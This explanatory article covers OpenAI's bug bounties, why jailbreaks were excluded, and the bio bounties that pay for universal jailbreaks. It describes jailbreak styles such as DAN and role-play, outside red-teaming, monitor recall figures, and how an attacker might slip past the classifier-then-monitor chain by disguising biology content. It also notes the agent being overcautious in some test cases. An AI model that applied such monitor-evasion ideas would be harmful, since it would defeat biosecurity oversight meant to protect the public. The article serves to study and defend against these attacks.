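# OpenAI's bug bounties: from excluding jailbreaks to paying for biosecurity jailbreaks

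## Bug bounties and jailbreaks: the background

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults in its systems under published rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened one in April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). It covered software faults but excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. OpenAI's public bounties still exclude them.

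Since July 2025, though, OpenAI has also run invitation-based challenges, called bio bounties, in which it pays for one kind of jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions about biology. The prize started at $25,000. OpenAI doubled it to $50,000 in July 2026, when it made the challenge a permanent program (OpenAI, 2026).

Bug bounties work very well for ordinary bugs, and most of the problems with paying for jailbreaks arise because jailbreaks don't fully fit the same procedure.

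### How a bug bounty works

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* describes a simple fault that OpenAI has used to illustrate its rewards, in which an attacker takes over someone's ChatGPT account by getting them to click one link. Suppose the login code is missing a check. After a user signs in, the server sends the browser to an address contained in the link, along with a token that proves who the user is, without checking that the address belongs to OpenAI. An attacker can put his own address in the link and receive the token when the victim clicks it.

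A researcher who suspects this first checks the scope, the list of systems and kinds of fault that the bounty accepts. Anything else is "out of scope" and earns nothing. OpenAI also limits how she can test, through rules published on Bugcrowd, the platform that handles submissions and payments. She may use only her own accounts, so she would set up two and try to use one to take over the other. If somebody else's data appears on her screen, she has to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies. In return, OpenAI offers safe harbor, which amounts to a promise to treat testing within the rules as authorized research rather than an attack.

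She then submits a report through Bugcrowd. The most useful part is the proof of concept, which here consists of the link, the steps, and the second account opened without its password. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it, and demonstrates the damage.

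The next step is triage, the sorting of incoming reports. Somebody has to reproduce the fault, check that it is in scope and check that nobody reported it earlier. Neowin's *OpenAI announces $20,000 cash prize for finding bugs in ChatGPT* reported that, according to the program's page when it opened, reviewers accepted or rejected around 75% of entries within about three hours. That is plenty of time for the login fault, since a reviewer only has to click the link and see whether the account opens. But reviewers also have to check the worthless reports, which pile up. The open-source project curl ended its own bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic.

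OpenAI rates the severity of each valid report, starting from Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a public table that ranks common kinds of vulnerability from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational, which pays nothing). OpenAI can raise or lower the rating at its discretion, depending on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. If it lowers a rating, it gives the researcher a detailed explanation.

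The rating sets the payment. OpenAI treats the one-click takeover as critical, and in its example the reward rises from $6,500, the top of the old ordinary range, to $51,577 under the rates introduced in November 2026. The new figure is a best case that includes bonuses. The base reward for a critical fault in a core product is now at most $30,000, which is multiplied by 1.30 if the fault is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. Reaching $51,577 requires another factor of 1.15, presumably the bonus for researchers on the top tier of the loyalty program.

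OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) raised the maximum base reward from $20,000 to $100,000. The same multiplication turns $100,000 into the $171,925 reported in headlines. OpenAI gave that sum as an illustration and had not paid it to anyone. Real payments can be much smaller. According to Punto Informatico, the security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 under the old rates for a flaw that let it read private chats.

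An engineer then fixes the vulnerability by adding the missing check, and the attack fails when someone clicks the link again. OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique vulnerability, provided that the report "leads to a code or configuration change". This condition assumes that there is some code or setting to change.

Disclosure is the last step, and the researcher keeps the details private until OpenAI's security team clears her to publish, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Some faults also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalog so that security staff everywhere can refer to them by the same name. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) generally reserves these numbers for faults in software it distributes and does not assign them to faults on its own servers, so the login bug would probably never get one.

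The bug bounty program works, at least by volume. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or roughly a dozen a month.

### What makes a jailbreak different

Under its CVE policy, OpenAI counts a fault as a technical vulnerability if it could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, software or data. Such a fault might let someone read or change data without permission, or take down a service. A typical jailbreak gets the model to answer a question it should have refused, which does none of these things. Any resulting harm depends on what the person does with the answer.

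Reproducing the fault is also harder. A language model writes its reply a piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can fail in one chat and succeed in the next. A reviewer therefore has to find out how often a prompt works, not just whether it works. If a prompt succeeds one time in ten, a reviewer who tries it twice will most likely see two refusals and close the report, but an attacker who tries it twenty times has about an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

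In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for AI abuse and safety faults that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Among other problems, it covers prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaking in which an outsider plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf, for example in a web browser). OpenAI (2026) requires the hijacking to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a hijacking that works 20% of the time would still worry most users.

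Even when a jailbreak works every time, someone has to judge the result. Some software bugs are easier to check. For example, ChatGPT can run Python code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and researchers sometimes wrongly believe they have broken out of it. OpenAI asks them for the output of one standard command, which shows whether the code is still running inside. No command can show whether a model has given dangerous help, so a person who knows the subject has to read the answer and decide whether it is correct, is detailed enough to matter, and goes beyond what a search engine would have turned up. Many jailbreaks that look alarming in a screenshot give only information that a search would also have found.

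Jailbreaks differ from software bugs most in how they are fixed. A model's refusals come from training, which adjusts a vast number of numerical values inside the model, rather than from rules written by a programmer. An engineer therefore can't just find the wrong value and correct it. A company can block the exact wording of a jailbreak, but an attacker can reword it. The company can also put filters around the model, as OpenAI does for biology, or train the model further, which is slow and may have side effects, such as making the model refuse students' homework questions.

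OpenAI describes that kind of work in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI credits new safety training techniques with making Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and cites offline tests along with internal and external attempts to break it. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it claims an improvement, not a complete fix. Nobody can say that jailbreaks in general have been fixed, as the engineer who repaired the login page could say of that hole.

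This was more or less OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks from its first bounty. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported the exclusion on the day of the launch. However, the distinction between jailbreaks and software bugs isn't perfectly clear. Many software bugs are intermittent too, and some jailbreaks probably exploit a gap in a filter that an engineer could close quickly. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks as such, but it leaves some room for fixable flaws. OpenAI may pay, case by case, for flaws outside its listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

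### One-off and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one reusable method for getting a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. It is much more useful to an attacker than a one-off jailbreak, which works for only one question. When the question changes, the model refuses again and the attacker has to start over.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several different prompts. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) had offered the same prizes a few weeks earlier for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the user's behalf.

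A prompt has to be very reliable to win the larger prize. If it works on each question 90% of the time, and each question gets one independent try, it works on all ten in about 35% of runs. At 50% per question, it does so in about one run in a thousand. With five questions, the number in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), prompts with those success rates would pass in about 59% and 3% of runs. The shorter test is therefore easier to pass by luck, unless its questions are harder.

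A "universal" jailbreak is universal only for a particular list of questions. A method that works on ten biology questions could fail on an eleventh, and it may be useless for getting a model to write malware. The list still makes a universal jailbreak better suited to a bounty than an ordinary one, because it provides a fixed test that somebody can be the first to pass. After changing the model or its filters, OpenAI can also run the same prompt against the same questions to see if the change helped.

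### Red teaming and the Preparedness Framework

Red teaming is another way to find weaknesses before an enemy does. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission; heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes red teams as groups that try to get past security measures in a simulated attack. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to do this continuously against its corporate, cloud and production systems. A hired team is normally paid whether or not it gets in. The bio bounties combine features of red teaming and bug bounties, because OpenAI chooses the participants in advance, many of them experienced red-teamers, but pays them only for results.

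The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. Its upper rating levels are High and Critical. For example, The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, Critical in cybersecurity, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Biology is rated separately, and the bio bounties test the safeguards that a High rating in biology requires.

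OpenAI reports on all this in its system cards. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, has sections on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

### Timeline

- April 11, 2023: OpenAI launches its bug bounty on Bugcrowd, now the Security Bug Bounty.
- July 17, 2025: OpenAI opens applications for the agent round, the first bio bounty, on ChatGPT agent.
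- August 25 to September 16, 2025: OpenAI takes applications for the GPT-5 round until September 15 and starts testing the next day.
- March 25, 2026: OpenAI launches the public Safety Bug Bounty.
- April 23, 2026: OpenAI opens applications for the GPT-5.5 round.
- July 9, 2026: OpenAI announces the standing program, which starts with GPT-5.6, and doubles the prize to $50,000.
- November 2, 2026: OpenAI raises the rewards in the Security Bug Bounty, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, as Pogorelec reported the next day.

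## The 2023 program and why it refused jailbreaks

In March 2023, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave one of the earliest public hints of a bounty when he reposted a jailbreak tweeted by Alex Albert, a student who ran a website that collected jailbreak prompts. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red-teamers, according to *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). The bounty program opened a few weeks later, but it excluded jailbreaks.

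On March 20, a serious software bug also caused ChatGPT to start showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. The library kept a pool of shared connections, each of which worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers. If the server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next user of that connection could receive it. The bug may also have exposed payment-related details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

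The leak may well have sped up the bounty's launch, but that is a guess based on the timing. OpenAI didn't mention a bounty in its account of the leak, or the leak when it announced the bounty on April 11. SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program* covered both, and also reported that a Bugcrowd researcher, Gal Nagli, had offered in March to help OpenAI catch such problems if it paid for them.

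### What OpenAI paid for

The program covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's website, research organization, and API, which lets other companies' software use the models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Could Earn up to $20,000 Uncovering ChatGPT Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI wanted reports of faults in logins and permissions, payment problems, and flaws in the plug-ins it had written itself.

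The program also covered some systems that OpenAI didn't own. Mc Gowran (2023), in *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*, names Google, Stripe and Intercom among them, and says researchers could search them only for confidential OpenAI information. So a researcher could report an internal OpenAI document publicly exposed on another company's service, but couldn't look for security flaws in Google itself. The program paid nothing for stolen passwords or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

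OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for ordinary vulnerabilities and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. On the first day it rewarded 14 vulnerabilities, at an average of $1,287.50. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, found that most awards were between $200 and $300, while one was for $6,500. The average is a bit misleading because that one award made up more than a third of the roughly $18,000 paid.

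The average reward soon fell. By mid-June the program had accepted 50 vulnerabilities at about $786 each, and more than 4,500 researchers had signed up, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. That is about $39,000 in total, or less than $9 per registered researcher. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, thought the low number of rewards made sense because OpenAI was a young company with few systems exposed to the internet. He compared it with an old carmaker, also a Bugcrowd client, that had accumulated a lot of forgotten equipment through acquisitions.

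### The exclusion

OpenAI put the exclusion under a line in capitals telling readers to stop, read it and not skim. Issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope". BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced the text at launch, with four examples of what OpenAI would not pay for:

- jailbreaks and safety bypasses, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known prompt that told ChatGPT to play a different AI model
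- getting the model to say bad things to the user
- getting it to explain how to do bad things
- getting it to write malicious code

A second list covered hallucinations, which are plausible but false output. It included getting the model to pretend to reveal secrets or be a computer running code. These entries were presumably meant for beginners, because ChatGPT will invent a list of files if asked to act as a server, and a new bug hunter could mistake that for a break-in.

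OpenAI would consider a prompt-related issue only if it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". OpenAI gave no example in this passage, but a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal another user's stored chats would presumably qualify, while one that only made it write a virus would not.

Everything else had to go through a separate form for feedback on model behavior. OpenAI said it wanted these reports because its researchers could use them to improve the model, but it would not accept them through Bugcrowd or pay for them. It promised a prompt first response to bounty hunters, but not to people who used the form.

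### Does OpenAI's reason hold up?

OpenAI said it excluded jailbreaks because model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This explanation contains three claims, some more convincing than others: that jailbreaks aren't discrete, that nobody can fix them directly, and that a bounty is therefore the wrong channel.

It is much easier to tell jailbreak prompts apart than the weaknesses behind them. A prompt is a piece of text, so a reviewer can record who sent it and when. Albert's website listed jailbreaks one by one, and visitors voted on how well each worked. With DAN, users told ChatGPT to play an unrestricted AI, and with another prompt on the site, they told it to play an evil confidant. Those could count as two bugs or as one bug that involves role-play. A bounty program has to decide which, because it rewards unique findings, and otherwise a hunter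 could rename the character and claim another reward.

OpenAI could have dealt with this by paying once per technique. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists several families of attack that outside researchers had published, including persuasion and the use of languages with little training text. Somebody would have had to decide whether each submission was a new technique or a variation on an old one, and people would have argued about it. Ordinary bug bounties manage despite similar arguments about duplicates, so this part of OpenAI's reason describes a real problem but doesn't show that paying for jailbreaks was impossible.

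The claim about fixing is much stronger, as the March leak shows. That bug also depended on chance, because each connection had only a small probability of returning the wrong person's data. But its cause lay in one part of one library, and once the engineers found it, they could remove it with a patch.

Nothing similar happened with jailbreaks. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 with stronger restrictions, and the evil-confidant prompt worked on it only occasionally. But Albert told Metz about a newer prompt that could still get GPT-4 to give instructions for making a weapon. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks would stop working as the models changed and people would find new ones.

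A bounty could still be a suitable channel for jailbreak reports, because a company can pay for information as well as for repairs. OpenAI was asking for these reports and had just said that they helped it improve its models, so they could have been worth paying for.

According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI had already run a trial of a safety bounty for ChatGPT, which drew over 1,500 submissions with little publicity and $20,000 of prizes in API credit. The whole prize fund equaled the top reward for a single software bug in the 2023 program. The number of submissions doesn't measure their quality, but it shows that people would take part for fairly small prizes.

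Outsiders also thought safety bounties could work. A report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, proposed three kinds of bounty program, mainly for language models, and its author expected AI companies to develop better ones in time. Other companies have since split on whether to pay for jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that drew out detailed answers about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Google's bounty still excludes jailbreaks.

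Anthropic's offer avoided most of the problems above because it covered only one kind of jailbreak on a few dangerous subjects, which is far easier to judge than "getting the model to say bad things". So OpenAI had a good argument against a public bounty for every jailbreak, but a much weaker one for excluding jailbreaks entirely.

OpenAI probably also excluded jailbreaks to avoid getting more reports than it could handle, though it didn't give this reason. Finding a login flaw takes some skill, but anyone who can type can attempt a jailbreak. Even without jailbreaks, the program drew an initial response that Ellis called "noisy", including many people who Ellis said might not otherwise have joined a bounty. If half of the 4,500 people who signed up had each sent in one rude answer from ChatGPT, reviewers would have had more than 2,000 screenshots to read.

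### What security researchers said

The first reactions were mostly favorable. Mike Thompson, who managed information security at the internet provider Zen, told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI urgently needed a bounty because excitement about ChatGPT had overshadowed the risks. Ellis also praised the program, though OpenAI was his customer.

Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security firm Tanium, defended the exclusion. She told SiliconANGLE that a company can leave a problem out of its bounty and still work on it internally, and that limiting the scope often helps it follow up on every report it receives. She also thought that harmful output was "more of an issue with the training model itself" than a specific bug.

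OpenAI's behavior over the next month fits her reading. It was evidently willing to let strangers attack its safeguards, but not through Bugcrowd. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that by May 10 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others had agreed to provide models for public testing by hackers.

The harshest early criticism was about secrecy rather than jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, called the confidentiality rule "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She argued that the best researchers won't promise silence for pay they might never get, and that the public should know about flaws a company decides not to fix.

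OpenAI didn't ask for permanent silence. But it only aimed to clear reports within 90 days and set no deadline, so a researcher whose report it had shelved could wait indefinitely. Moussouris had a point in worrying about such cases.

The most serious objection to the treatment of jailbreaks came almost a year later, from Longpre and colleagues, and concerned legal protection rather than payment. They pointed out that AI companies' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, while the safe harbors attached to their bounties protected only traditional security research. A researcher who jailbroke the model to study its safeguards could lose her account and, in theory, be sued by the company, while one who broke into a test account under the rules was promised legal protection.

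An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that violated its policies. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They knew of cases where OpenAI had suspended people doing public interest research, but gave no details, to protect those involved. They acknowledged that their evidence came from informal discussions with researchers who had gone ahead with their work despite the risk, which leaves out anyone who was scared off.

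Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to not suing researchers who follow disclosure rules, and to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts. These commitments would cover any flaw, including jailbreaks. They argue that criminals couldn't gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on what a person had done, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would forfeit it.

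That works well for lawsuits, which are slow anyway, but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking about weapons has to decide immediately whether to cut him off. So they suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal. Either would help, but an honest researcher would still be locked out while she waits for an appeal.

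### Changes since 2023

OpenAI accepted part of this criticism after reading an early draft of the paper. It extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries were still unclear.

In a later version of the Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI promises safe harbor for research on model issues. It also says it may reward academic research on model safety, submitted as papers by email, in "some very limited cases". This version probably dates from before March 2025, because it still gives $20,000 as the maximum. The four examples and the reason for excluding them are the same as at launch.

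OpenAI also added the passage mentioned earlier on ChatGPT's Python sandbox. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, Willison found it more useful than the feature's official documentation.

OpenAI changed the program's payments much more than its exclusion of jailbreaks. In March 2025 it raised the maximum fivefold, to $100,000, for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". It also added temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw. The first ran until April 30 and rewarded access-control flaws, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities*. In a typical access-control flaw, a user changes an ID number in a request and receives somebody else's record. The maximum was still $100,000 when DIGIT reported on the launch of the Safety Bug Bounty in 2026.

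Higher maximum rewards didn't restore the pace of the first weeks. The program accepted about 25 vulnerabilities a month up to mid-June 2023, then averaged about 11 a month until March 2026, when Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reported a total of 409. A slowdown is fairly normal, since the first hunters find the easy bugs, and it doesn't show whether the later finds were more serious.

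The exclusion almost certainly still stands. OpenAI didn't mention jailbreaks when it raised the payments in March 2025, and a year later it kept them out of the Safety Bug Bounty as well. The older program is meant for security vulnerabilities, so it is very unlikely to accept them now. The stated reason has barely changed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, OpenAI excludes disallowed content from the newer program because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

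## The biological safeguards that a jailbreak had to defeat

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, it treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, which requires extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a model reaches this level when it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision a precaution.

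OpenAI argued that small improvements add up. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. If OpenAI had waited for a single release that made an obvious difference, it might have crossed the threshold without noticing.

OpenAI tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals to see what the model could do. This version beat most PhD-level experts on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, but fell short of the experts' consensus score. It also did worse than the median expert when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty lab procedure.

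SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests AI models, gave the agent ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with the agent. They thought it would most help graduate students and others with lab experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months. Since the threshold is about novices, this was fairly weak evidence that the agent had reached it, although the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

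### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how they would do it, and where the defender could stop them. OpenAI built its biological threat model with outside experts in biosecurity and virology. It covers novices who want to obtain or make a known biological threat and use it, and experts who could do the same more easily with AI. The definition of High capability covers only novices, but OpenAI wanted safeguards against both groups before launch.

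OpenAI then broke the path from intention to harm into steps and looked for the critical ones. A step was critical if an attacker couldn't skip it, many kinds of attacker shared it, and AI would help a lot with it. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm.

If that is right, a single leaked answer isn't a disaster, and OpenAI has time to notice the person asking. A universal jailbreak is much more dangerous, because it could keep working for all that time. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work on these safeguards.

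The claim about weeks or months is plausible, but it is an expert judgment rather than a measurement. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) keeps largely the same threat model and presents the attacker's need for repeated troubleshooting as a hypothesis. The claim also gets weaker as models improve. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours attacking the agent and found that it could combine background, planning and practical help in a single conversation better than earlier models. OpenAI has fewer chances to catch an attacker who needs fewer conversations.

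OpenAI also sorted biological content into three categories, which Teran compares to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Red covers help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. Yellow covers detailed help with designing, changing or growing biological agents that can reproduce. Most of the difficulty is here, because vaccine researchers need the same help that an attacker could use. Green covers general explanation that wouldn't let anyone carry out an experiment.

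Teran, a consultant for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. OpenAI tried both to block every dangerous question and to look for patterns of prolonged misuse, though Teran wrote that it did only the second.

### The layers

If a user asks the agent for detailed help with an experiment in the yellow category, the first obstacle is the model's training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, which have both good and harmful uses.

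OpenAI tested the agent with difficult prompts written by red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 78% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI didn't rate High. It also responded safely to about 97% of prompts that resembled real users' traffic but were still selected for risk.

If the model answers anyway, two other models check the conversation. The first, a fast topical classifier, separates biology from everything else. In testing, it caught 96.0% of the biology-related content (its recall). About a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but this does little harm because flagged content only goes on to the next check.

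That check is the reasoning monitor, which determines whether a response belongs to one of the forbidden categories and blocks it if so. On a set of challenging cases, its recall was 0.838, meaning it missed about 16 of every 100 dangerous cases. Its precision was 0.647, meaning about 35 of every 100 cases it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI preferred false alarms to misses and admitted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

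These scores come from a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard by including borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Biology experts labeled each example by hand. The monitor would probably miss a smaller share of the dangerous requests in an ordinary sample.

The two checks scan all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer, so they can catch a harmful answer even if they missed the question. A user might still briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments would rarely contain enough detail to be dangerous.

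The last layer, account review, is the only one that can block a user and not just an answer. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, look for users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans these users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may report them to the police in extreme cases.

OpenAI tested this layer by sending two days of its red teamers' traffic through it. Every red teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. But the red teamers were presumably asking one dangerous question after another. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the layer would catch a user who spreads questions over months and several accounts, or of how many innocent biologists would end up in the same queue.

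### How often would every layer fail?

It is tempting to multiply these figures. The model gave unsafe responses to 0.121 of the hardest prompts. To block one of those responses, the classifier has to recognize that it is about biology, and the monitor then has to recognize that it is dangerous. If the two succeed independently, both do so 0.960 × 0.838 = 80.4% of the time and miss the remaining 19.6%. The share of the hardest prompts that gets past everything is then:

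0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 such prompts would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But he would fail about 98 times, which would give OpenAI many opportunities to notice him. His chance of getting ten dangerous answers in a row would be less than one in ten quadrillion, so a universal jailbreak looks practically impossible on these numbers.

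The calculation is misleading because the three figures come from different tests. The 0.121 comes from prompts that experts wrote to defeat the model, the 0.960 from content that resembled everyday traffic, and the 0.838 from cases chosen because they were hard for the monitor. Nobody has published results from running one set of prompts through all three layers, so the true share could be well above or below 2.4%.

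The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. An average of 2.4% could mean that every prompt has a 2.4% chance of working, or that 2.4% of prompts use a method that always works and the rest never work. In the second case, anyone who finds the method can get all ten answers. A universal jailbreak is such a method, so multiplying average failure rates can't show how likely one is.

The arrangement of the layers also makes it easier for both to fail together. The monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so an attacker who makes a conversation look unrelated to biology avoids both. The attacker would have to keep this up through their messages, the tool calls and the final answer, which is harder than doing it once but still takes only one trick.

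OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that dangerous biology cases that get past one of its checks are more likely to get past the other. OpenAI reports that its checks caught 87.7% of these cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the model's output, and 94.8% overall. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If the checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of cases (0.123 × 0.103), but they missed 5.2%, about four times as many. This comparison is rough because the three figures may not cover exactly the same examples.

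### Testing before the release

Outsiders attacked the whole system before launch, which is a better test than multiplying scores. In one campaign, OpenAI had 16 experienced red teamers, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, use a pre-release version of the agent with its safety training and early versions of the two checks. Each picked a scoring sheet representing a route to harm in the threat model, tried to score as high as possible, and submitted the resulting conversations.

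They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They flagged the other 69 as safe but worth examining, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that, before release, it either patched each of these or decided after manual review that the content was allowed.

It doesn't say how many fell into each group, which makes the result hard to interpret. Sixteen real failures would be much worse than two real failures and 14 answers that were fine after all. We also can't infer how often attacks succeeded from 16 out of 179, or 9%, because the red teamers chose which conversations to submit and OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts.

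FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each defeating some but not all of the layers.

However, FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, making this monitoring a potential "single point of failure". It still preferred this to checking only the final answer, because the reasoning gives the monitor more evidence of what the model is trying to do. Overall, it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

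The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the most serious problems. It discovered seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched the system between rounds. The early rounds used o3 and an older set of safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but OpenAI published no separate count of the center's biology findings.

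UK AISI had advantages an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. It could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's written reasoning, so it could see why an attack had failed and adjust the attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) adds that the company gave UK AISI versions of the model with some guardrails removed and switched off account bans during testing.

OpenAI trained some of its classifiers further on the attacks that UK AISI had found. Other fixes addressed flaws that were much like ordinary software bugs, where the product's setup let harmful content enter or leave without triggering the checks.

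This work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, by which time UK AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger. Universal attacks still existed, but OpenAI reports that finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. A real attacker would therefore probably lose his account before he finished, provided that account review works as well in practice as it did in the two-day test and that he has no supply of new accounts.

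OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help beginners. After a trial run with its own red teamers, it recruited contractors through a vendor who had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. The contractors took two 60-minute quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with search engines and no AI, the other with ChatGPT agent. On one topic the average score rose from 44.7% without ChatGPT agent to 50.5% with it, and on the other it fell from 37.8% to 36.9%.

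OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and the rise of almost six points on the first topic was within the margin of error. The quiz also lasted only an hour, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model keeps trying for weeks or months. OpenAI nevertheless cites the result as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous information a bit at a time, which such a short quiz can't really show.

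### The rapid remediation protocol

OpenAI acknowledged that people might still discover universal jailbreaks after the release. It set up the rapid remediation protocol to deal with them, in roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI learns of a possible jailbreak from social media or elsewhere online, from real users' biology-related queries, or from its bounty.
2. The report goes to a rapid remediation team, which tries to reproduce the jailbreak.
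3. The team confirms that the safeguards really did miss it.
4. The team closes the gap by patching the automated checks, and may also update OpenAI's policy and safety tests or decide that the model needs retraining.
5. In regular reviews after the release, the team goes over all the vulnerabilities it has detected and what it did about each one.

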